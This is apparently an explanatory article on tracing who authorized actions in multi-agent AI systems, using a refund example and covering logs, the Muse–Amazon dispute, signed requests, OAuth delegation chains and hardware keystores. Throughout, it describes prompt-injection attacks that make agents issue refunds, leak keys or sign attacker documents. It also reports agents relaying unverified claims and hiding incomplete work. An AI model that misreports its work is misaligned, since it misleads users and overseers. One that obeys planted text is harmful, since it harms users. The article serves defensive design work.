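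The name looks more reliable after each step, although nobody has checked it. Text from a customer is now in the records of a payment company that authenticated the sender. An investigator may also mistake the copies for independent confirmation. Suppose that, before the investigator reads the logs, each of 50 employees is equally likely to have asked for the refund, and that an entry with Ben's name is 20 times as likely if he asked as if he didn't. One such entry raises the probability that Ben asked from 2% to about 29%. Three independent entries would raise it to about 99.4%, because each would multiply the odds by 20. But if the sub-agent and the payment service only copied the name from the support agent, their entries add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 29%.

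There is some evidence that agents pass on claims unchecked. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In a further experiment, they required agents based on six models to use sub-agents. The reviews covered more files, but when a review was incomplete, the agent did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it could see a reservation page it had not looked at, then acted as if the booking were confirmed. Nothing in the results showed the recipient that the first step was unsupported.

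Besides putting the wrong name in the log, planted text can get the sub-agent to issue a refund that the customer has no permission to issue. The customer doesn't need to steal a password, because the payment service checks the sub-agent's permissions and not the customer's. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with special permissions misuses them for someone who lacks them.

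In *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) argue that wherever one agent hands work to another, a compromised agent can forge, drop or misrepresent the identity behind the request. They call this a classic instance of the confused deputy problem. That is true if the false identity gets a privileged program to do something it otherwise wouldn't. But if Ana was entitled to request the refund and the model wrote "Ben" by mistake, the record is false and nobody has gained any authority. A customer could also talk the agent into an unjustified refund while every field in the request, including "requested by: customer", is true. Correcting the names would therefore not stop every misuse of authority.

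Akidau and colleagues work at Redpanda, the company behind the system their paper presents. The system keeps identity information out of the agents' reach. They treat agents and external tools as untrusted, but they trust the platform and its administrators. Their threat model therefore covers a sub-agent that copies "Ben" from a bad source, but not a shop that runs the platform itself and enters "Ben" on purpose.

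To learn where the name came from, an investigator has to trace it back to the first record that contains it. If the model's output has "Ana" and the gateway received "Ben", the investigator should check the client software. If "Ben" first appears in the model's output, the most likely cause is a model error. If "Ben" was already in something the model read, the investigator needs to know who wrote that text and whether the model misunderstood it. If the shop is a suspect, the payment company needs evidence from outside the shop, such as an airline's record that Ben was on a plane at 14:02.

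## Omitted fields and unrecorded actions

An investigator can trace Ben's name back to its source only if each step left a record with a name in it. Often a field is missing, such as when a refund entry has nothing in requested_by, or a whole record is missing because the log has no entry for something the agent did. An agent can also fail to disclose that it is an agent. If Ana gives it her password, the payment company's entry looks complete, with her name, the time and the amount, but doesn't show that software issued the refund.

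| Omission | What the auditor sees | How the auditor might discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | A $480 refund with requested_by blank | By reading the entry |
| Missing record | Nothing | By comparing the log with the payment company's books |
| Undisclosed agent | An ordinary refund by Ana | Ana objects, or the clicks come too fast for a person |

Many omissions are innocent. The support agent may drop Ana's name when it summarises her message. Nian and colleagues point out that people routinely copy agents' output into emails, reports and other systems, which strips the metadata. They also find that current logs rarely show retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as separate steps. In MCP, a developer can configure a client not to send its name.

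The shop may also have good reasons, including privacy law, to keep its employees' names from another company. It could instead send a staff number that only the shop can match to a person. The payment company could later ask whose number it was, but would have to rely on the shop to answer honestly.

### What an empty log means

An auditor can expose a false statement by comparing it with another record, such as the staff calendar, but a missing entry leaves no statement to compare. If the log for Sunday is empty, there may have been no refunds, the software may have failed to record one, or somebody may have deleted the entry.

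Anyone who opens an entry can see that a field is blank, while a false name such as "Ben" looks normal. Omission is harder to detect than forgery mainly when the whole record is missing or the agent is undisclosed.

How much an empty log proves depends on how reliably the software records refunds. Suppose the shop issues a refund on 30% of Sundays, never more than one, and the software fails to log 5% of those refunds. If a Sunday's log is empty, there is about a 2% chance that the shop issued a refund that day. If the software fails to log half the refunds, the chance is about 18%. The auditor can't work out the failure rate from the log alone, because the missing refunds don't appear in it.

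Nian and colleagues have the same difficulty with their measure of how much of an agent's work a log covers. It can't distinguish a step that never took place from one the software didn't record. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each step may be necessary, and leave the problem open. In the refund example, the software could write "approval check started" and then "approved", "refused" or "not needed". A start without an end would expose a crash. Numbered entries would also help, since an auditor who finds entries 3 and 5 would look for entry 4. But if the agent issues a refund by a route that bypasses the logging software, the log has neither a marker nor a gap in the numbers. The shop then needs somebody else's record, such as a receipt from the payment company.

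### "Refunds above $400 need approval"

A log can also have an entry for every refund and still be useless for checking a particular rule. Nian and colleagues study this problem for structural policies, which are rules a program can check against a log. Each check returns comply, violate, or undecidable, which they write as ⊥.

Suppose the shop raises its approval threshold from $250 to $400. To check whether refunds follow the new rule, a program needs the amount of each refund and the supervisor's decision.

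| What the log contains | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A $480 refund that a supervisor approved beforehand | Comply |
| A $480 refund that went out after a supervisor refused it | Violate |
| A $480 refund, with no approval field in any relevant record | Undecidable |

In general, let π be the rule, F the set of fields it requires, and S the recorded steps that could help to decide it. If S is not empty, and F contains a field that is missing from every step in S, then π(L) = ⊥, where L is the log. Because S includes the approval step, the approval can be recorded in a separate entry for the supervisor's decision instead of in the refund entry, provided that the auditor can link it to order 7731.

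The result holds because different events can leave the same log. Suppose two afternoons differ only in whether a supervisor approved the $480 refund. If the software doesn't record approvals, the logs are identical. A program that reads only the log has to give the same answer for both afternoons, so an answer of "comply" or "violate" would be wrong for one of them.

Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, but it has practical consequences. The shop could log 10,000 refunds with 30 fields each and still be unable to check the rule for any refund above $400. Adding the approval field today won't help with last month's refunds, because no one can recover the missing data from the log.

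Because the rule is conditional, the proposition should be read as requiring an approval field only for refunds above $400. A literal reading would also make a $300 refund undecidable if the log has no approval field, even though the amount alone shows that the refund complied.

It also assumes that the log contains at least one relevant step. If the $480 refund has no entry, a program that searches for unapproved refunds finds none, and the shop may appear to comply. An operator who wants a clean report would therefore have more reason to omit the whole record than to omit only the approval. An auditor who penalises undecidable results but never checks whether the log is complete strengthens that incentive.

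### Recovering an author from the text

If the logs are gone, an investigator may have only the text that the agents produced. Nian and colleagues report experiments with implicit execution tracing, a method for identifying which agent wrote which part of the text. The operator has to install it before the logs go missing.

A language model writes by choosing tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time according to a set of probabilities. The method shifts these probabilities slightly, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor who holds the registry of keys can later look for the patterns. A program scores successive short stretches of text and marks where the best match changes from one agent to another.

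The experiments used groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The overlap between the recovered passages and the true ones was 0.814 to 0.843, where 1 is perfect. The recovered order of the agents' passages was also close to the true order, with a similarity score of 0.912 to 0.949.

The researchers then damaged the evidence by removing the agents' names, shuffling the boundaries between their turns, or replacing sensitive information with placeholders. With all names removed, the method scored 21.51% to 24.45% on agent-level attribution, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the alternatives. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The alternatives did far worse than that, so the score presumably requires more than naming one agent. The method is clearly better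 than the alternatives, but its accuracy is too low to justify disciplining an employee.

The method would help little with the refund. The sub-agent's payment call is only a few dozen tokens long, probably too short for a statistical pattern to show up. Ana typed her own message, so it contains no pattern, and even a perfect result would trace the refund back only to the support agent. Nian and colleagues state that the method can't repair an altered record or check whether an action followed a rule. It recovers the order of the passages in the final text, but not which agents communicated with each other. The researchers tested it only against accidental damage, so it is unclear how well the pattern would survive someone rewriting the text to remove it.

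It suits a long report by several agents better than a payment, and the researchers don't offer it as a substitute for logging. Delay is a weak reason not to keep logs, since Aegis, their tool for intercepting and recording calls, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

### The trouble with required fields

A server can prevent missing fields by requiring them, as the Model Context Protocol does for the protocol version but not for the client's name. However, the server often can't check whether the value it receives is true. If the payment company starts to reject refunds with an empty requested_by, a developer at the shop who only wants the refunds to work can make "Ana" the default value, which turns the omission into a forgery.

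The requirement is still an improvement if enough of the new names are correct. In an invented example, the field is optional at first, 700 of 1,000 refunds have a name, and 98% of those names are correct. The company then makes the field mandatory.

| Policy | Correct names | Wrong names | Blank | Share of names that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | 686 | 14 | 300 | 98% |
| Mandatory, 95% of new names correct | 971 | 29 | 0 | 97.1% |
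| Mandatory, 80% of new names correct | 926 | 74 | 0 | 92.6% |
| Mandatory, 50% of new names correct | 836 | 164 | 0 | 83.6% |

Suppose an investigator spends one hour searching when a name is blank, and five hours when it is wrong because someone has to clear an innocent employee first. If the company investigated every refund, the 300 blanks would take 300 hours. If 80% of the new names are correct, the other 60 also take 300 hours, so the requirement saves no time. In general, the requirement helps if the share of correct new names exceeds 1 − (harm from a blank ÷ harm from a wrong name). This threshold gets closer to 100% as false accusations do more harm.

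This calculation makes the requirement look better than it is, because it ignores the effect on the 700 names that clients would have supplied anyway. Investigators could rely on those names before, but now they can't distinguish them from names that clients added only to get a refund through. A blank can also be a useful warning, like the missing "approved by Ana" in the earlier example, and investigators lose that warning if every client fills in the field because refunds require it.

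Requiring a field works best when the true value is as easy to send as a false one. For example, a client's software can attach its version number automatically, so a developer has no reason to invent one. It also helps if a false answer has consequences that a blank would not, as under a contract that makes the shop liable only for the names it sends.

Required fields work badly when the sender doesn't have the answer. If the support agent never passed on Ana's name, the sub-agent has to guess one to fill the field. The payment company could avoid this by accepting "unknown" as a value, much as MCP accepts empty braces in the capabilities field. It could then count the unknowns and ask the shop about them. But if it refuses every refund marked "unknown", clients still have a reason to make up a name.

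### Amazon's dispute with Meta

Amazon has required agents to identify themselves since at least May 2025. Its *Conditions of Use* (2025) tell agents to include "Agent/" followed by their name in the user agent string of every web request. This string is the text with which a browser or other program describes itself to a website. Agents must also stay away if Amazon asks them to, must not imitate human typing or clicking, and must answer truthfully when a question is meant to establish whether a person or a computer is using the site. The requirement to answer truthfully makes concealment easier to prove, because an agent that claims to be human has made a false statement, while one that stays silent has not. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* describes the same identification requirement in a later version of the conditions.

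On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that runs on a computer in the cloud and can shop for its user. Muse uses a browser for services without a public API, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026). Amazon began blocking it on 20 September, as Bishop (2026) first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Meta had declined a request to remove the agent from Amazon's site, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

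Amazon complained that Meta had not told it about Muse's access, that Muse "doesn't identify itself when it browses" and that Muse appears to store customers' credentials. An Amazon spokesperson said that such applications should "operate openly" and respect a service's decision whether to take part. Amazon had used nearly the same words about Comet, the AI company Perplexity's browser, which has a shopping agent.

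Meta's published statements address credentials more directly than disclosure. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta's launch announcement as saying that "Muse has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". On disclosure, Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) reports Meta's remark that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". It comes from a passage about data and advertising, so it is weak evidence that Meta planned to hide the agent from shops. However, Meta's public list of its five web crawlers gives no user agent string for Muse, which fits Amazon's account.

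Muse browses with a real version of Chromium, the software Google Chrome is based on, so its user agent string can name the browser correctly and still omit the agent. A check for blank fields would not catch the omission, and an auditor would mistake the visit for an ordinary customer's.

If Muse orders the wrong pram, Amazon's record points to the customer. Amazon's Conditions of Use also make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, a US appeals court ruled in August 2026 that under the federal anti-hacking law, the shopper is accessing the site, not the company behind the agent. The court left open whether this changes if the company controls the agent in a way that gets it into Amazon's servers. That could matter for Muse, which, unlike Perplexity's Comet, doesn't run on the shopper's own machine.

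Meta is more likely to have the evidence of what Muse did. Meta (2026) says that a separate agent called Sentinel has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet, so Meta is well placed to keep a record of it. Amazon would have to know that Muse was involved and then ask Meta for that record.

Amazon recognised Muse without the identifying text. Search Engine Journal notes that neither Amazon nor the first report explained how. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine attributes it to patterns in Muse's traffic, and calls this an expensive and brittle substitute for cooperation between the two companies. It also compares fixed identifying text to stating a name at an unmonitored door, since any program could send "Agent/Muse". A website can check such a name more easily if the company also publishes the network addresses its agent uses, as Amazon does for a tool that fetches web pages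 at a user's request. Signed web requests are a stronger remedy, discussed under signed identity.

Muse also had a commercial reason to leave out its name, because identifying itself would have made it easier to exclude. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. When Search Engine Journal read Amazon's file on 22 September, the file listed 99 agents that should avoid the entire site, including one that Google uses for shopping. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports Perplexity's argument that an agent inherits its user's permissions, as well as the fear that disclosure rules will protect Amazon's own assistant from competition.

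Perplexity's argument is more about access than accountability. A customer can be entitled to send an agent and still need a record showing that the agent placed the order. The worry about competition is reasonable, though, because if a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, most of the agents it gets will be ones that don't. Amazon would probably get more honest answers if it required agents to identify themselves but decided separately whether to admit them.

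Disclosure alone would not have ended the dispute. Herrera (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, that the companies were negotiating, mainly about search results and advertising, and had not reached a deal. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, and a shopping agent could bypass the adverts.

### Counting agents that don't identify themselves

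It is hard to measure how many agents behave like Muse, because a website owner who counts user agent strings finds only the agents that identify themselves. If the owner counts 200 visits from such agents, they can't tell whether those are all the agent visits or a fifth of them.

Looking for machine-like behaviour has a different problem, which is that it can mistake people for agents. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 apparently human visits come from undisclosed agents, and that a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of the real people. It would flag 800 agents and 990 people, so the owner would count 1,790 agents when there were 1,000.

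A researcher could instead read what developers publish about their agents, but that gives a share of products, which can be very different from the share of visits. Meta documents five crawlers but not Muse, which more than 10 million people had set up by October, according to Herrera. One undocumented agent could therefore account for a lot of traffic. A better test is to send each agent to a website the researcher controls, record the identification it provides, and weight the results by how much people use each product.

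Commits, which are saved changes to a software project, raise the same difficulty. Some coding agents add a line that names them as a co-author, but a developer can delete the line or copy the agent's code into a commit by hand. If 50 of 1,000 commits have such a label, an agent probably contributed to at least 5% of them, but the number of agent-assisted commits among the other 950 is unknown. To find it, a researcher would have to match the commits against records of the agents' sessions. If those records showed that agents had contributed to 400 of the 1,000 commits, including all 50 with a label, 87.5% of the agents' commits would be unlabelled.

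## Signed identity and signed delegation

Identifying text such as "Agent/Muse" is easy to leave out or copy. A digital signature can't make an agent identify itself, but it makes copying hard because only someone with the private key can produce one. A server can also sign a statement about the people and agents behind a request. The payment company then gets Ana's name from a server that checked her login rather than from a language model.

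*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that people would know whom to investigate after an incident. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues, 2025) described how a user could give an agent a signed statement of what it may do for them. The design is based on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, because many companies already use both.

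### A signed refund request

Web Bot Auth lets agents and other automated programs sign their web requests. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a finished standard for signing parts of a request. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the details in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards.

Suppose the shop signs its refund requests this way. It generates a pair of keys, which it can do without anyone's permission, then keeps the private key in its agent system and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website, shop.example. After the sub-agent's model produces the refund call, the client software signs the request and adds three headers: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the shop's web address.

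The payment company downloads the shop's public keys from that address and picks the one the request refers to. It then checks that the signature matches the covered parts of the request and has not expired. It must also check that the key came from that address. If it looked up keys without checking where they came from, an attacker could sign with a key from attacker.example, give shop.example as the address, and have the request attributed to the shop. Meunier and Major point out that the shop could not notice or stop this, because the payment company would never contact its website.

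If all the checks succeed, the payment company can conclude that someone with a key published at the shop's address signed the covered parts. According to Meunier and Major, the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the refund. It is still much better evidence than clientInfo, because anyone can type "support-agent", but an outsider would have to steal the shop's key or take over its website to pass the checks.

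A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. The draft requires it to cover just the name of the receiving server (or the full address of the request) and the signer's address. It recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but a proxy that handles it in transit, or anyone who finds it in a debugging log, could reuse the signature.

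| What the signature covers | What someone with a copy of it could do |
|---|---|
| The payment service's name | Attach it to any request to that service until it expires |
| The method and path as well | Attach it to a different refund, because an MCP server receives all its tool calls at one address |
| A hash of the body as well | Send the same refund request again |
| A one-time number as well, which the service remembers | Nothing useful |

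MCP puts both the amount and requested_by in the body, so with a minimal signature, someone could change $480 to $4,800, or "Ana" to "Ben", without invalidating the signature. Meunier and Major leave the body out because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and a compulsory hash would force every agent to hold the whole body in memory before sending it. That makes sense for a search engine's crawler, but a payment company should refuse any signature that doesn't cover the body.

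The draft also forbids signatures based on a shared secret. If the shop and the payment company shared one, either could have signed a disputed request, and an auditor couldn't tell which one did.

The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The shop can remove the key from the list on its website, but the payment company may go on accepting it until its saved copy of the list expires. In the draft's example, that copy lasts for a day. To rely on a signature from around the time of a theft, an investigator needs to know when the shop removed the key and when the payment company last downloaded the list.

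Web Bot Auth would have suited Muse technically. Meunier and Major mention agents that need to present themselves as Chromium so that pages display properly, but also want websites to recognise them. If Muse had signed its requests, Amazon could have checked the signature instead of inferring the agent's presence from traffic. But signing is voluntary, and an agent that a website has blocked can abandon its address and set up a new one. The draft includes nothing to prevent this, because it is meant for honest clients that want to be recognised.

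As of September 2026, the method was a working-group draft that expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. Some agents already send signatures in an older format, so websites that want to check them have to support a standard that is still changing.

### Tokens that only one key can use

A signature on a request can show that it came from the shop, but permission to issue refunds usually comes from a token. If the agent's token is a bearer token and an intruder finds a copy in a debugging log, the payment company's log will attribute the intruder's refunds to the shop's agent.

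To prevent this, the server that issues the token can include a hash of the client's public key. With each request, the client signs a short statement containing the time, the method, the address and a hash of the token. The payment company checks that the key used to sign the statement matches the hash in the token. OAuth's standard for this is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). Its signed statement doesn't cover the body of the request either, so it protects the token but not the amount.

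| What the intruder has | Bearer token | Token bound to a key |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Can request refunds until it expires | Can't use it |
| Copies of the token and the private key | Can request refunds | Can request refunds |
| Control of the agent, but no copy of the key | Can request refunds from anywhere | Can request refunds only through the agent's system |

A token can also specify which service should accept it. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, a practitioner's guide, says that since June 2025 MCP has required servers to reject tokens issued for another server, even if the signature is valid. This prevents a dishonest warehouse service from using the token it received from the shop's agent to request refunds. It doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen refund token at the payment service. The guide claims that many MCP servers skip the check, though it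 attributes most of the security flaws it lists to other causes.

### Who gives the program its name

The signing methods above don't determine how a program gets its key or its name. Large companies often handle this with workload identity, which identifies running programs instead of people. In SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, a trusted service on each machine checks facts about a program, such as the account it runs under and the software package it came from, and compares them with a list that the shop's administrators wrote. If they match, the service gives the program a short-lived certificate for a name such as spiffe://shop.example/refund-agent.

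The program doesn't choose this name, unlike the name it reports in clientInfo. If planted text led the sub-agent to call itself the warehouse system, the name on its certificate would still be refund-agent. Inside the shop, the certificate is good evidence of which program made a request. For the payment company, it is still the shop's own statement about its software, because the shop controls the list.

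The IETF has a working group on carrying such identities between systems, called Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE), which was still active in late 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a joint session with the OAuth group at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, where participants discussed what an OAuth client identifier identifies.

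MCP has a simpler method for clients that are new to a server. Under the older method, a client registers itself under any name it likes with an authorization server, which issues tokens. The July 2026 revision deprecated this in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents, but the older method will remain available for at least twelve months. The client's identifier is now a web address, such as https://shop.example/support-agent.json. The authorization server downloads the document at that address, which lists the client's name and the addresses to which the server may send the result of a login. According to the proposal for the change, trust in the client comes from its domain. Support for these documents is recommended but not compulsory, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

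The playbook overstates this protection when it claims that impersonating a client by registering a lookalike becomes impossible. A document at shop-support.example can still give "Support Agent" as its name, and a user who reads only the name may approve it. An impostor can also send the genuine document's address, which is public. The authorization server normally stops the impostor by sending the login result only to the addresses listed in the document. For a desktop program, that address is often on the user's computer, where another program may be able to receive the result. The shop can prevent this by putting a public key in the document, if the authorization server then makes the client prove that it has the private key.

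The July revision also requires clients to check the authorization server's name whenever a login response includes it, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. Without this check, a dishonest server could trick a client into sending a login code to the wrong server.

None of these names necessarily identifies the agent that took the action. Suppose that at 14:02 the shop is running 30 copies of its refund sub-agent, one for each conversation. All 30 typically have the same name, so the payment company's log contains "refund-agent" for every refund. If Ana and Ben were both talking to the support agent at that moment, the name doesn't identify which conversation led to the $480 refund. If only one copy read a customer's planted text, the log doesn't distinguish it from the other 29. Flanagan acknowledges that specialists have not always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and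 a particular running instance.

The shop could fix this by having its software assign an identifier to each copy when it starts, include it in the certificate and record which conversation it belongs to. The model should have no say in the identifier, or it would be just another self-reported field. The payment company wouldn't need to know who Ana is, because it could give the identifier to the shop and ask. (Identifiers that many services can link together also have a privacy cost.)

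### Ana, the agent and the sub-agent in one token

Even a perfect identifier for the sub-agent doesn't show that it acted for Ana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, defines a way to record in a token whom the sub-agent is acting for. The standard lets a program exchange one token for another at an authorization server, then use the new token for the next step.

It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If the sub-agent impersonates Ana, its token contains only her name, and the payment company can't tell the sub-agent from Ana. This is safer than giving the agent her password, since the token can be short-lived and restricted to refunds, but the log is just as misleading. With delegation, the token identifies both Ana and the agent acting for her.

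Suppose Ana logs in through the shop's authorization server. The support agent sends that server a token that represents Ana and another that represents itself, and receives a combined token. It passes this to the sub-agent, which repeats the exchange with a token of its own. The server then issues a token with these contents, which it signs:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "ana@shop.example",
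  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "iat": 1791381720,
  "exp": 1791381780,
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "support-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The issuer (iss) is the shop's authorization server, the subject (sub) is Ana, and the audience (aud) is the payment service. The two long numbers are the times of issue and expiry, one minute apart. The outer "act" entry identifies the current actor (the sub-agent), and the entry nested inside it identifies the earlier actor (the support agent).

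Ana's name in this token comes from her login, and no model wrote it. Planted text could still lead the sub-agent to write "Ben" in requested_by, but the token's subject would still be Ana. The payment company could notice the contradiction and reject the refund. If it stores the token with the refund, an auditor can recover the whole chain, which was impossible with the original log.

Under the standard, the payment company must consider only the token's main contents and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only", so the company may not refuse the refund on the grounds that it distrusts the support agent named in the nested entry. An auditor can still use that entry as history, which is how Jones describes it.

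It is fairly weak history, though. The authorization server signs the token as a whole, but the support agent doesn't sign its own entry, so the auditor relies on the server to have recorded each exchange correctly. The standard doesn't specify how much anyone should trust that server, and it lets its users decide whether tokens need signatures. The nested entries contain only identities. They don't show when the support agent received its authority, what limits applied to it or what the agent told the sub-agent to do, and nothing in this token refers to order 7731 or $480.

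### Lost and mixed-up chains

A program in the middle of the chain can lose or change the context, sometimes without breaking any rule.

| What happens | What the new token contains | What an investigator could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent sends Ana's original token without one for itself | Ana only | Ana issued the refund by hand |
| The sub-agent uses its own credentials without Ana's token | The sub-agent only | Nobody asked for the refund |
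| The support agent mixes up two conversations and sends Ben's token | Ben, with the right agents | Ben asked for the refund |

Mixing up Ben's and Ana's tokens is the most troubling case, because the authorization server signs a false chain even though each part of it is true. Ben did log in, and the support agent is entitled to act for him, so checking each token separately finds nothing wrong. The standard allows a token to specify who may act for its subject. This would stop an unknown program from using Ben's token, but not the support agent, which may act for both employees. To catch the error, the server would need to check which conversation each token belongs to.

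The standard also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if Ana changes her mind and the shop cancels her token, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires. This is a good reason to make such tokens expire after a minute rather than a day.

Several people have proposed additions to the standard. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe that it has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain across several exchanges. They define six variants, which differ in how much of the chain a receiver sees and whether the chain is only declared or can be verified. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for actors in different kinds of tokens, including each actor's type. Both were individual proposals in spring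 2026, so the payment company can't assume that its customers' software supports either.

Another response is to narrow the authority at each step, which Surapani and colleagues regard as a mark of a well-designed chain. The sub-agent's token could permit only the $480 refund on order 7731. If the sub-agent then follows planted text and tries to refund another order, the payment company will refuse. The narrow token is also better evidence, because it can't be left over from a different task.

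Narrowing the token is most useful if the limits come from Ana's message, or from a form she fills in, before the agent reads anything else. If the support agent requests the narrow token after reading the planted text, it may request one for the wrong order. The authorization server would still refuse $4,800, because Ana's limit is $500, but it would allow $500 on the customer's other order.

The example also assumes that the payment company accepts tokens from the shop's server, but many services accept only their own. With an Identity Assertion Grant, the shop's server signs a statement about Ana addressed to the payment company's authorization server, and the agent exchanges it there for a token. The agent can't alter the statement, so the payment company receives Ana's name unchanged. If the agent sends the statement about Ben by mistake, the payment company receives Ben's name with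 a valid signature.

Cross App Access, which MCP added in November 2025, uses this method. According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), it moves authorization from the individual to the organisation, so employees no longer have to approve every connection themselves. Ana's name in such a token therefore shows that the shop allowed the agent to act for her, but she may never have seen a request for approval.

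MCP-I, a proposed extension to MCP by the identity company Vouched, prompts the user more often. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), from a meeting of a web standards group, describe a demonstration in which an agent could browse a shop freely but needed the user's approval on a separate page to buy a hammer. The approval produced a signed credential, and every tool call carried a signed proof. The page listed the tools and permissions the agent requested, so Ana's approval would show that she let the agent issue refunds but not that she wanted this particular refund. One participant noted that MCP-I handles delegation differently from the group's own approach, so companies may face competing formats.

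All of these methods require the service to understand tokens or proofs. Sweeney (2026), who is building a product for agent credentials, describes shopping agents on retail sites where the only proof of identity is a login cookie. The retailer sees only a customer's session, with no delegation chain. Muse works in much the same way because it browses as its user. Sweeney raised this in reply to a proposal for an IETF working group on auditing agents. The group's draft charter lists the difficulty of linking an action to a specific user, agent instance or delegation. The proposal had reached an exploratory session by the San Francisco meeting.

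### Valid signatures from a misled agent

A false request can carry a valid signature. Suppose the payment company receives 100 false refund requests a year in the shop's name. Of these, 60 come from outsiders who typed "support-agent", 25 from the shop's agents after a customer planted text, 12 from model errors and three from a dishonest manager. Signature checks would stop the 60 from outsiders, but the other 40 would arrive with valid signatures, so an auditor should not take a valid signature as proof that a request was proper.

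An agent may also leak the key itself. Developers often store keys in ordinary files, where any tool the agent uses can read them. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) cites the agent framework OpenClaw, which leaked private keys less than five minutes after an attacker emailed it planted instructions. The paper proposes keeping the key in a hardware keystore, a device that creates the key and signs with it but never releases it.

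Their experiments tested how much this helps. Agents based on three models had to sign documents while exposed to text planted to make them sign a different document or reveal the key. Each model tried each of the 12 combinations of task and attack four times, giving 144 attempts.

| Attack | Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the key | None, key in an ordinary file | 8 of 36 |
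| Reveal the key | Keystore | 0 of 36 |
| Sign the wrong document | Keystore only | 18 of 108 |
| Sign the wrong document | Keystore and a prior commitment | 0 of 108 |

The keystore stopped key theft because there was no longer a key file to read. But it couldn't distinguish a signature the user wanted from one an attacker had requested through the agent. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the keystore as the privileged program.

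The prior commitment stopped the agents from signing the wrong document. Before the agent reads anything, the user or a trusted program registers a hash of the document to be signed, and the software around the keystore refuses to sign anything else. The agent can't access the tool that registers the hash. It is not very surprising that no attacks succeeded with this check in place, since a document with the wrong hash can't pass it. The 18 successful attacks with the keystore alone are more informative. That rate would also vary a lot with the model, since the researchers excluded a fourth model that followed the planted text in only one of 48 attempts.

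A commitment is possible only if someone knows the content in advance, so there is nothing to register when the user asks an agent to "process my inbox and sign anything that needs signing". Sambrook and Sovio tested two alternatives in further experiments, with attacks hidden in tool descriptions.

One was a second language model that compared the user's request with the file the agent wanted to sign. When the user asked for contract.txt and the attacker substituted appendix_b.txt, the checker blocked all 60 attempts. When the attacker's file was called contract_v2_final_approved.txt, the checker blocked none, and the attack succeeded in 44 of 60 attempts, compared with 45 without the checker. An attacker can easily choose a plausible name, so the result against appendix_b.txt is weak evidence that the checker protects users.

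The other alternative was to require a person's approval for any signature without a commitment. None of 60 attack attempts succeeded, but no person was deciding whether to approve them. The system treated a lack of response as a refusal, and in the tests of legitimate work it approved requests automatically. The experiment therefore shows that the agent couldn't get a signature without the approval step, but not that a busy employee would notice anything wrong with contract_v2_final_approved.txt. The researchers acknowledge that frequent requests can lead people to approve without looking.

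They ran the attacks only with a software imitation of a keystore, though they also tested the system on a real security chip. Using the imitation shouldn't affect which requests the software refuses, but it does affect speed. A signature with the simple checks took about 10 milliseconds with the imitation and 350 with the chip, and the language-model checker added about a second. That delay is acceptable for a refund but would be slow for a service that signs thousands of requests a minute.

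A key for refunds should work on the same principle. Ana's message already contains the order number and the amount, so ordinary software could register "refund, order 7731, $480" before the support agent opens the order history. Sambrook and Sovio suggest the same for payments, with the amount and recipient fixed before the agent reads an invoice. If the agent then requests a refund of $4,800 or for a different order, the keystore will not sign. It would still sign the $480 refund if Ana were wrong about the duplicate charge. It would also sign whatever a dishonest manager registered, because the shop controls the commitments.

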